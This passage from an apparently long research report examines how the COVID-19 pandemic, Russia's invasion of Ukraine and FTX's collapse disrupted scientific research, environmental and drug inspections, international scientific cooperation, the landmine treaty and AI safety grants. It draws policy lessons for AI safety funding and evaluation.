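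Scientists in laboratory fields such as biochemistry and chemistry lost 30% to 40% of their research time. Those in mathematics, computer science and economics lost the least. But losses varied far more among scientists within a field than between fields. After controlling for field and other characteristics, Myers and colleagues found that research time fell about 16 percentage points more for scientists with a child under five, and about 4 points more for women.

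Several of the same researchers ran a similar survey in January 2021, with a new random sample and 2,447 usable replies. Gao, Yin and colleagues found that the working week was by then only 2.2 hours shorter than before the pandemic (*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, 2021). Physics World's *New non-COVID research projects plunge by a third* gives a figure of 6,982 for January, but this is the total for both surveys.

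In the January questionnaire, the scientists also reported how many research projects they had started in 2019 and in 2020. The average fell from about 2.5 to 1.8, and the share who had started none rose from 9% to 27%. About a third of the scientists had done some work on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in hours, papers or new projects. The others reported working 5% less, publishing 9% fewer papers, submitting 15% fewer and starting 36% fewer projects. They had normally started about three projects a year, so this was roughly one fewer each.

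The supplement to the preprint, Gao, Yin and colleagues' *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), gives the last figure as 57% in one place. The 36% is more believable because if a third of scientists had no change and the rest lost 36%, the average loss would be 24%, close to the 26% the team calculated for everyone.

Even the 36% needs some care because of how the researchers divided the scientists. Taking up COVID-19 research in 2020 usually meant starting a new project, so the division makes the COVID group look better and the other group look worse. The totals also don't show when COVID projects replaced other work. A scientist who normally starts three projects a year, and who started three in 2020 including two on COVID-19, reports no decline even though work on her older subject has shrunk. New projects outside COVID research could therefore have fallen by more than 26% across the whole sample.

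Research attention shifted heavily to COVID-19. A database search by Gao and colleagues found more than 216,000 papers related to it from 2020 alone. Clinical and social scientists were among the most likely to take up the subject, and physicists were among the least likely.

### Why fields that needed no laboratory also lost projects

Gao and colleagues found that women and parents of young children again reported the largest losses in new projects, but the differences between fields had narrowed. In the raw figures, biochemists, biologists and astronomers started 38% to 44% fewer projects, while economists and humanities scholars had smaller losses. After the researchers adjusted for sex, children and COVID-related work, only biochemists differed significantly from the average, with a larger fall.

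Scientists who needed little more than a computer had kept most of their research time in April, yet they too began fewer projects over the year, a drop that closed laboratories can't explain. Gao and colleagues suggest causes shared by all fields, such as the loss of face-to-face contact, heavier teaching, stress and uncertainty about the future, but they can't separate these with their data. Much AI safety work is done on computers, but a group that can work from home may still produce fewer new ideas than usual.

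The researchers also looked for signs of lost contact in about 9.5 million articles and preprints from 2019 and 2020. For each paper, they calculated the share of author pairs who had never published together before. In 2020, this share was about 40% higher than the 2019 level on COVID papers and about 5% lower on other papers. Among preprints, the decline was greater in the second half of the year. One would expect a modest fall this early, since many 2020 papers came from partnerships that began before the pandemic.

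The study of the First World War left open whether late journals or lost meetings did more of the harm. The pandemic helps separate the two, because in 2020 scientists could still read almost everything online while in-person meetings nearly stopped. New partnerships and new projects fell, which fits the view that personal contact matters in its own right. This evidence is only suggestive, because scientists were also looking after children and worrying about their health, and because the survey measured projects, whereas the war study measured papers and discoveries.

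### When a missing project shows up

Publication counts showed little sign of disruption in 2020. According to Gao and colleagues, scientists as a whole published more articles and preprints on non-COVID subjects than in 2019. Many may have used the lockdown to write up finished experiments or return to old data.

Suppose a laboratory starts three projects a year, and each leads to one paper three years later. In 2020 it starts only two. It still publishes three papers a year through 2022, because those come from projects that began between 2017 and 2019. Its output drops to two papers in 2023, when few people would connect the drop with the pandemic. If the laboratory starts four projects in 2021 to make up for the missing one, one paper comes out a year late, but if it goes back to starting three, that paper is never published.

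The surveys end in January 2021, so they can't show which of these happened. They do show that counting papers in 2020 would have been a poor way for a funder to judge the damage, which appeared first in the number of new projects. The same applies to a shock in AI safety funding, although the delay between starting a project and publishing is probably shorter because AI safety researchers often post results within months.

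The figures also depend on memory, because scientists had to recall in January 2021 what they had begun in 2019. Gao and colleagues compared the number of publications that people reported with a publication database and found correlations of 0.71 for 2019 and 0.75 for 2020, where 1 would mean that scientists ranked in the same order in both sources. This supports the reported publication counts, but there is no public register for checking the reported numbers of new projects. People may also recognise something as a project only after it has made some progress. They would then undercount the most recent projects, and the latest year would appear to have fewer new projects even in normal times.

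Only about 1% of the people who received the January email gave a usable reply, and those who had a bad year may have been more eager to answer. The pandemic affected every group of scientists, so the researchers could only use 2019 as a comparison. The decline is probably real, since new co-authorships also fell and do not depend on anyone's memory, but its exact size is much less certain.

### The EPA's temporary enforcement policy

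A university can postpone a new project without endangering anyone, but factories that stayed open during the pandemic could still pollute. On 26 March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to seek penalties from companies that missed routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting, as long as the agency agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Bodine, its head of enforcement, set out the terms in the memorandum *COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020).

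Under the EPA's policy, a company had to make every effort to comply and, if it failed, to record what it had missed, when, and how the pandemic caused the lapse. If reporting the lapse was impractical, the company could keep the record and provide it on request. The policy did not cover criminal violations, and companies still had to report accidental releases. The EPA also expected drinking water suppliers to continue their normal sampling.

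The EPA relaxed the duty to measure pollution but formally kept the duty to limit it. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explained that the agency had not broadly waived pollution control requirements and had told members of Congress that it would check companies' reasons case by case after the pandemic. Critics replied that regulators often learn about excess pollution from those measurements, so a breach could go unnoticed while monitoring was suspended.

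The policy began without an end date, and the EPA promised only seven days' notice before ending it. On 13 May nine states sued, arguing that the agency had in effect waived enforcement and exceeded its powers. The agency's inspector general and Democratic members of Congress also objected. At the end of June, the EPA set an expiry date of 31 August (Wilner, 2020).

After the restart, whether companies had to make up missed tasks depended on how often the tasks were due. Companies had to catch up on annual and twice-yearly monitoring as soon as they reasonably could. In general, the EPA did not plan to ask them to make up anything due more often than every three months. This was practical, since a water sample missed in April cannot be taken in September, but it left permanent gaps in the record.

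Few companies formally used the exemption. The Hill's *350 facilities skip reporting water pollution under temporary EPA rule* quotes Bodine's count of about 300 out of more than 49,600 holders of water discharge permits, or 0.6%, and counts 352 on a later list. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network that tracks federal environmental data, found in *More Permission to Pollute* that 325 facilities told the EPA COVID-19 had kept them from filing their water reports, while 16,550 filed late or not at all.

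That larger number is hard to interpret without the figure for a normal year, because some companies always file late. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, cites another environmental organisation's count of 40% fewer smokestack tests than in the same period of 2019. That count is also hard to interpret, because some of the smokestacks may have belonged to factories that had shut down. Still, both counts suggest that the number of companies claiming an exemption was a poor guide to how much monitoring had stopped.

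### Did pollution rise?

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared counties to test whether the EPA's policy affected air pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's register of industrial sites that release toxic chemicals. They compared the third of counties with the most sites, at least six each, with counties that had fewer sites but at least one emitting into the air. If lax enforcement led to more pollution, the heavily industrial counties should have been affected more. Their equation has much the same form as the one for wartime scientists, with counties in place of people and the EPA's policy in place of the war. The controls include stay-at-home orders and mobile-phone data on how far people travelled, since lockdowns cut traffic. Persico and Johnson estimated the extra change in counties with many sites as an increase of 0.82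 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, or about 12%. A later version put the increase at 14%, according to Grist.

The estimate is plausible but not conclusive. The pollution data run only from 24 February to 25 April 2020, so the comparison can't rule out that industrial counties differ from others every spring. The policy also took effect during the lockdowns, and phone data on travel would not capture changes in factory output. Companies may have maintained their filters less carefully when they expected fewer checks, but the economists did not observe what happened inside the plants.

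Their health results deserve less weight. Persico and Johnson estimated that one extra microgram of fine particles nearly doubled the daily death rate from COVID-19, which seems a very large effect. Their data on cases and deaths began on 22 March, four days before the policy, so they had almost no earlier data to check whether the two groups of counties had been following the same trend. The estimates also changed between versions. Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports 39% more cases and 19% more deaths in the affected counties, while Grist reports 53% and 10%. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, rejected the finding.

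A smaller study supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. In *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two pairs of counties in California. They found that fine-particle levels near oil refineries stayed at their 2009–2019 average, although the lockdown should have lowered them. With one refinery county and one comparison county, any local difference could explain the result.

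### Inspections from a distance

State and local agencies carry out about 98.5% of the checks on air pollution from factories, power plants and refineries. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) compared the number of checks they made in the fiscal year ending in September 2020 with the average for the previous four years. At the largest sources of pollution, on-site checks fell by 25%, but off-site checks, such as reviews of documents and test results, rose by 4%, so the total fell by only 2%.

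The total number of checks hardly changed because most had always been off-site. The 25% fall understates the drop during the lockdowns, since more than five months of that fiscal year came before the pandemic. In July 2020 the EPA gave agencies more freedom to count off-site reviews towards their inspection targets. More than a year later, it had not assessed whether those reviews met its standards. The inspector general thought the switch reasonable but warned that off-site reviews may be less effective at finding violations. An inspector who visits a plant can see equipment that the company has added or changed, and can check whether the paperwork matches it.

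States later made up some of the shortfall. The number of checks at large sources was 16% below average from April to June 2020 and 9% above it from July to September. Changes varied widely by jurisdiction, from a fall of 88% to a rise of 234%. Activity fell by more than 85% in both Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and more than tripled in North Carolina and New Mexico. The inspector general did not verify the data, so some of this variation may reflect differences in what states reported.

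California classed inspectors at the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency as essential workers, so the stay-at-home order did not apply to them. The agency still stopped visits while it worked out how to conduct them safely, and many companies restricted access until they had negotiated a procedure. It resumed some visits in April, paused them again in the summer and was not fully operational until November. Agreeing on a procedure in advance could have shortened the first stoppage, though it would not have removed the danger from the virus.

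Federal inspections took longer to recover. According to Newsday (2023), the EPA's own inspectors made more site visits in 2023 than in any other year since the pandemic began, though not necessarily as many as in 2019.

### The backlog of drug inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects more than 1,600 drug factories a year at home and abroad, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers*. In March 2020 it paused most of these inspections to protect its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been concerned about the FDA's oversight of foreign drug factories since 2009, and it then examined the effects of the pause.

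HSToday reports that after the pause began, the FDA carried out three foreign inspections in the rest of the fiscal year and failed to complete more than 1,000 of the inspections it had planned for the year. In their place, it relied on inspections by foreign regulators, asked companies for records and tested drug samples. It had already judged inspections by certain European regulators equivalent to its own, so those could fully replace a visit. Records and samples gave useful information but did not count as equivalent. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2021), drawing on GAO's work, reports that the FDA greatly expanded its use of these methods but still built up a backlog of mandatory on-site inspections.

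Part of the problem predated the pandemic. At the end of 2016, the FDA had never inspected 963 foreign drug factories. By the end of 2019, it had visited 496 of them and removed 361 from its list, for example because they had closed or did not supply the United States, according to Fierce Pharma. That left about 106. The agency was still catching up when the pandemic interrupted its work, and it had little spare capacity to make up another thousand missed visits.

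The FDA's backlog of foreign inspections outlasted the travel restrictions. At a congressional hearing in February 2024, GAO said that the agency had a plan to fill its vacancies and catch up, according to Citeline's *Congress Explores Plans For Catching Up On US FDA Foreign Inspections*. By that November, staffing seems to have become a larger obstacle than the virus, and GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) urged the agency to do more to keep its inspectors.

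### Suspended, replaced or left undone

Once the EPA set an end date for its policy, companies knew when they would again face penalties, and the suspension lasted less than six months. But the end date could not restore the frequent measurements that companies had missed. The state air agencies had no common date for resuming visits, yet as a group their inspections partly recovered within months. The FDA had far more trouble recovering, probably because it needed scarce, experienced staff to travel abroad and already had a backlog.

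Remote work was most useful where regulators had decided beforehand what it could replace. The FDA could accept European inspections immediately because it had already assessed the regulators who carried them out. The EPA allowed off-site reviews first and put off judging their quality. AI safety institutes could follow the FDA's example by agreeing in advance when one country's test of a model can replace another's. They would also find remote work easier than factory inspectors do, since evaluators can run most tests of a model over a network, although checking the physical security of model weights is more like inspecting a factory.

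The effect of a missed inspection also depended on whether the product could go on sale without it. Citeline's *Forty-Eight US FDA Drug Application Decisions Delayed By Pandemic's Deferred Inspections* reports that the FDA delayed 48 decisions on drug applications because it had trouble inspecting or assessing the factories. The delays hurt the companies and perhaps patients, but they kept the safeguard in place. Factories already supplying the market could generally keep selling while routine inspections waited. Companies have much more reason to press for an inspection that is holding up an application than for a routine one they have missed.

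Frontier safety frameworks contain promises to test models before release and promises to monitor them afterwards. If a company can't do the promised testing, it has to delay the release to keep its word, and customers and investors will notice. Monitoring can lapse without any visible change in the product. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug company can't approve its own application, while under a voluntary framework the AI company usually decides both whether the testing was adequate and whether to release the model.

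## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, shared laboratories and the landmine ban

Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The fighting itself stopped research in parts of Ukraine. Elsewhere, governments and laboratories decided whether to keep working with Russia, and their options depended heavily on agreements they had signed years earlier.

### Who left Ukrainian science

In the autumn of 2022, researchers surveyed 2,559 Ukrainian scientists and estimated that 18.5% of the country's scientists had gone abroad, about the same share as in the general population. But the most productive scientists left at a higher rate than their colleagues. About three-quarters of those who left were women, since the government barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving.

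Of those who stayed, about 15% said they had left academia. Nearly a quarter had lost access to something they needed for their research, and about a fifth could not get into their institution. Across the whole group, including those abroad, average research time fell from about 13 hours a week to about 10. The study concluded that Ukraine had lost roughly a fifth of its research capacity.

They also estimated how much of the loss would last if the war ended at once. Scientists who had stayed in Ukraine but dropped out of research made up about 9% of the pre-war total, and the researchers assumed that half of them would never come back. Another 2.5% were abroad and unlikely to return. The permanent loss would then be

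0.5 × 9% + 2.5% = 7%.

The assumption that half would return is a guess, and the war went on long after the survey, so the figure is probably higher now. The survey may also have understated the damage at the time, because scientists in the worst situations were probably the least likely to reply. However, a different survey that autumn put the share of scientists abroad at only 12%.

Publication records show a smaller effect. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2024) found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers, and that about 5% of the most prolific were publishing with a foreign affiliation. These figures are consistent with the survey because many papers still reported earlier work, as in the first year of the pandemic. A scientist abroad on a short scholarship may also still list her Ukrainian university on her papers, and only about 14% of the emigrants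 in the survey had an academic contract of more than a year.

The war damaged buildings at 22% of Ukraine's top universities, but Ganguli and Waldinger attribute most of the fall in research output to the loss of people. Studies of earlier shocks suggest that countries can replace buildings more easily than scientists. Most foreign help seems to have gone to the minority of scientists who left, whereas the emergency grants of 1993 paid former Soviet scientists to stay in research. Remote access to foreign libraries and computers, or joint grants, could help those still in Ukraine at fairly low cost.

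### CERN waited for its agreement to expire

Ganguli and Waldinger also found that Ukrainian scientists' joint work with Russian colleagues fell by more than 40%. Elsewhere in Europe, the hardest decisions were about large shared machines that no country could easily build alone.

Russia was never a member of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider, but it was an observer, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before the invasion. Within two weeks of the invasion, CERN's Council, in which member governments vote, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new joint projects. Later in March, it endorsed a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff. Scientists from Russian institutes who were already part of CERN's experiments could continue under restrictions.

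Their participation rested on a five-year cooperation agreement from 2019, which would renew automatically for another five years unless either side gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date. In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement at the close of its five-year term. The Council confirmed this in December 2023, and cooperation stopped on 30 November 2024.

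Because CERN waited for the expiry date, it had 33 months from the invasion to prepare. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 90 scientists were able to stay at CERN by finding posts at European or American institutions. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely return to Russia and to those it needed to run the accelerator and experiments. Research teams handed over tasks and know-how to other institutions. About 100 PhD students had to leave but kept access to CERN data for a year so they could finish their theses.

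CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's expected contributions: 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. CERN's director for research thought the handover had worked in most cases, but accepted that there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". CERN excused Ukraine from its annual contributions for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the other member states paid the difference.

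CERN's rule applied to institutions, so a Russian physicist who found a job at a German university could continue to work at CERN. The boycott after 1918 was harsher because it excluded scientists by nationality.

The Council treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, differently. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, although Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Its separate agreement with CERN had the same renewal clause as Russia's, but in June 2022 CERN promised only to review it. Two years later, a proposal to end cooperation fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the Council. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the proposal, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Because CERN had not given notice, the agreement renewed automatically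 in January 2025.

Both agreements were exposed to the same war and had the same renewal clause, so the clause alone can't explain why only one ended. But under the clause, the agreements would renew automatically if the governments failed to agree, so abstaining in the vote on JINR had the same effect as voting to continue.

Physicists disagree about whether the exception was right. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for supplying the military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wanted to keep a channel open for the future. But the surviving cooperation is a weak channel, because CERN allows no new joint projects with JINR and accepts only scientists who were already involved. This excludes young physicists, who would have to rebuild the relationship after the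 war.

The experience at CERN suggests that AI safety researchers who rely on a company's models or a government's computers should have access agreements with a long notice period and a right to finish work already under way. Both limited the damage there when access ended.

### Why Russia stayed in ITER

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are its members and signed the project's treaty in 2006. They hope to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could become a practical source of energy.

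The treaty runs for 35 years, so its expiry date is too far off to offer the exit that CERN used. It contains no procedure for expelling a member. Since the treaty's tenth year, any member has been able to withdraw except the host, Euratom, which is the EU's atomic energy community. Ending the treaty early or amending it would require the agreement of every party, including Russia. The EU therefore can't remove Russia and has no right to leave. Russia would gain little by leaving, because a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost.

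The way members contribute makes it even harder to break with Russia. Russia is responsible for 9.1% of construction costs, but according to ITER, members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. If Russia had owed only cash, the other members could have covered its share, as CERN's partners did. To replace a specialised component, they would have to find another factory that can make it, and possibly wait years.

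One of Russia's components, a ring-shaped magnet for the top of the reactor, took more than eight years to make. It was due to leave Russia in May 2022, but sanctions kept Russian ships out of European ports and delayed it until November, according to Euronews (2022). A Russian scientist on the project said the reactor would not work without the magnet.

The EU's auditors warned that Russia's involvement in ITER could cause further delays and higher costs, Science|Business reported. ITER disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. Russia did deliver the magnet, but it left late, which gives the auditors some support. Russia also has a say in who else takes part. When the UK considered a looser association with ITER after leaving Euratom, it needed consent from the founding members, including Russia, according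 to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

Some European politicians want to reduce this dependence. In *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, the Swedish member of the European Parliament Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's membership "deeply problematic" but accepted that excluding it would endanger the whole project. The EU's energy commissioner replied that a state can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. In *The unpeaceful atom*, the Ukrainian energy analyst Lapenko (2026) objects that ITER has become an exception to sanctions and that Russia's role in supplying critical parts has grown since the invasion.

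The treaty explains why Russia is still a member of ITER, but it did not require ITER to sign a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory. ITER's director-general signed that agreement in Saint Petersburg in June 2026, and it covers joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). The following month ITER received Russia's science minister and a delegation of 20. ITER's managers appear to want the cooperation as well as being bound to it. In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said at a congress in Saint Petersburg that the project would be impossible without Russia, as the Russian news site Век reported.

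ITER's terms have protected a long research programme very well. But they would have kept any member in, whatever it did, and they left the other governments with almost no way to use the project to put pressure on Russia. CERN's renewable agreement let its members decide every five years whether to keep working with Russia, though this did some harm to the science.

### Missing measurements in the Arctic

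Arctic research needs access to Russia, which has about half of the Arctic Ocean's coastline and vast areas of permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. The eight Arctic states coordinate much of their environmental research through the Arctic Council, which they founded with a political declaration rather than a treaty. In March 2022, while Russia held the chair, the other seven states stopped attending the Council's meetings. They later resumed some projects without Russia. The working groups have since restored limited contact with Russian participants, mostly in writing and online.

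The eight governments had a binding agreement from 2017 to make it easier for scientists to reach one another's research areas and data. But it left visas, permits and funding subject to each country's own laws and resources, and most Western fieldwork in Russia still ended. The legal duty to "facilitate" research was much weaker than ITER members' specific obligations to deliver parts for a shared machine.

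In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (2024), Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues estimated how the loss of Russian stations affects Arctic research. They compared environmental conditions at the stations of INTERACT, the largest network of Arctic research stations, with conditions across the whole region, both with and without the Russian stations. Without them, the network represented the Arctic much less well. For some variables, the error was as large as the change scientists expect from global warming by the end of the century.

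Conclusions about the whole Arctic drawn from the remaining stations could therefore be badly wrong, even if every instrument worked perfectly. Part of the gap may eventually close, because Russian scientists can keep taking measurements and may share them later. The gap will remain where the work depended on foreign money, equipment or visits.

### The landmine treaty's exit clause

The war also tested a legally binding safety commitment. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Its members promised never to use such mines "under any circumstances", and not to make, store or transfer them. They agreed to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, and explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

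Article 20 of the landmine ban lets a member withdraw by notifying the other members, the UN Security Council and the UN secretary-general, with a full explanation of its reasons. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the secretary-general receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until that conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving the ban when they were most tempted to use mines.

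No member had ever left before 2025. Then five did, all of which border Russia, Belarus or both.

| Country | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

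The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty in March 2025. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended NATO's eastern flank. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced its own plan two weeks later. The treaty bound these countries but not Russia, which had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. All five governments said they would continue to follow the laws of war that protect civilians.

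Critics, including the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, replied that such mines harm soldiers and children alike. Most of the people they kill or injure are civilians, and this often happens years after the fighting has stopped. The critics also argued that a rule written for war is worth little if governments abandon it when war becomes more likely, and that these withdrawals would make it easier for other states to leave the treaty.

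The military case is harder to judge. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, but they combined anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. Anti-personnel mines make it slower and more dangerous for soldiers to clear anti-tank mines by hand, so they probably strengthen a minefield. The Ukrainian campaign does not show by how much, or whether remotely detonated explosives could do the same job. Norway, which has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does, stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision to leave.

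The five withdrawals complied with Article 20, and the article may have encouraged them. A government that expects a war and thinks it will need mines must withdraw at least six months before the fighting starts, because it can't withdraw during the war. This gives it a reason to leave early, possibly before it is sure that it needs to. Exit clauses in AI safety pledges could have the same effect if they couldn't be used during an emergency. How much this mattered in 2025 is unclear, since the five governments might have left under any rule.

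Ukraine, a member since 2006, could not leave the treaty the same way, because Article 20 would have kept it bound until the end of the war. The United States had agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw in June 2025, but in July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's use of mines had created circumstances that did not exist when Ukraine joined and that nobody could have foreseen.

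General treaty law allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Several members objected that the Ottawa treaty has no provision for suspension, and that a promise covering "any circumstances" must apply in wartime. The objection is strong, because accepting Ukraine's argument would leave the wartime restriction in Article 20 with almost no purpose. In practice, though, Ukraine is in a strong position because the treaty has no court or inspectorate that could make the country comply. The treaty relies on members' reports, fact-finding missions and pressure from other governments, and few governments want to press a country under invasion.

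The ban still has about 160 members. The five countries that left can now legally make, buy and lay anti-personnel mines, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to produce them.

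## The collapse of FTX and the loss of AI safety grants

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022. Its failure mainly hurt the few fields that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had chosen to fund, including AI safety, whereas wars and pandemics disrupt almost every field of science at once. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

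### The Future Fund's nine months

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including research on pandemics and advanced AI. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, its website listed 262 grants and investments totaling $132 million, according to the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023).

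MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, declined a $485,000 grant listed on the Future Fund's website and asked the fund to remove the entry, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022) puts the amount earmarked for AI safety at $30 million. That was more than a quarter of what the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together paid or promised for AI safety in 2022.

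In early November the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

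### Unpaid grants, plans and reputations

Bloomberg reported that about $90 million the fund had promised would never reach recipients. The figure comes from one unnamed person familiar with the fund, and it includes grants for work on pandemics and other subjects as well as AI.

One of the unpaid grants was for Korbinian Kettnaker, who had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs, and he expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. He told Howcroft that he did not at first realise the news about FTX affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, but he couldn't find one and left the next day.

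Grantees with a binding agreement could ask the bankruptcy court to treat them as unsecured creditors, people owed money that isn't backed by collateral. In the first days, nobody knew whether any money would be left to pay them.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, never received money from FTX, but it made decisions based on money that FTX had not yet promised to anyone. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), writes in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Because money seemed plentiful, Open Philanthropy lowered its standards and helped buy Wytham Abbey, a venue in Oxford for conferences and workshops. After FTX collapsed, the Abbey no longer met Open Philanthropy's standards, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell it.

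The Abbey also damaged reputations. Critics called it a castle and treated it as proof of hypocrisy, which Berger thinks harmed many people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Grantees, meanwhile, had accepted money that might belong to defrauded customers. A lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg thought non-profits couldn't have been expected to detect a fraud that large professional investors had missed. That seems right for most of them, although the research group Our World in Data turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer, for reasons it did not disclose.

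### How clawback works

In a clawback, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate recover money the company paid out before it failed. The estate is everything the company still owns, including its legal claims against others. Its managers must collect as much as they reasonably can for the creditors, who at FTX were mostly customers.

The estate's managers can bring a preference claim to recover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which began in mid-August 2022. The rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of the others. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned that the estate would probably ask for such grants back. A reader replied that other lawyers thought preference claims very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees, perhaps because a gift does not repay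 a debt.

For older payments, the managers can allege a fraudulent transfer, which reaches back two years under federal bankruptcy law and further under some state laws. They can argue either that the company moved the money to keep it from its creditors, or that the company was already insolvent and received much less than it gave. A research grant is vulnerable to the second argument because the donor gets nothing back that it could sell. The recipient may have to repay the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud. The Future Fund opened nine months before the bankruptcy, so every grant it paid fell within the two years.

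If a research group received $100,000 in April 2022 and another $100,000 in September, the estate could bring a preference claim only for the September payment, but it could allege a fraudulent transfer for both. The estate would usually begin with a letter demanding the money. The group could then pay, negotiate or refuse. If it refused, the estate could file a complaint in the bankruptcy court, and if the group ignored the complaint, it would probably lose by default. The estate could also pursue anyone to whom the group had passed the money. Because the estate had two years to sue, the group might not know until November 2024 whether it could keep the $200,000.

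The estate went after the largest donations first. Its lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, and by 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. These figures come from the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, as relayed by Open Philanthropy's lawyers in *FTX Examiner Report*. The estate decided that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than it would bring in, but many people with grants below $50,000 had already received demand letters.

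The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Most remaining grantees were then safe from lawsuits unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. Some recipients outside the United States may face longer time limits under their own countries' laws.

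The threat of clawback left some grantees with money they could not safely spend on salaries, long before the estate recovered any of it. The health charity 1Day Sooner, for example, had received $350,000 in August 2022 and told Bloomberg after the collapse that it had no immediate plans to spend it.

### What happened to the recipients

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. It decided that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set aside the full amount and returned it to the FTX estate in 2024, less legal and administrative costs, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. The decision was fairly easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC acknowledged that the decision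 was harder for organisations that had already spent the money.

One of those supporters, Open Philanthropy, awarded the center $1.25 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* dates that grant to November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, since Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support that followed an earlier one from March.

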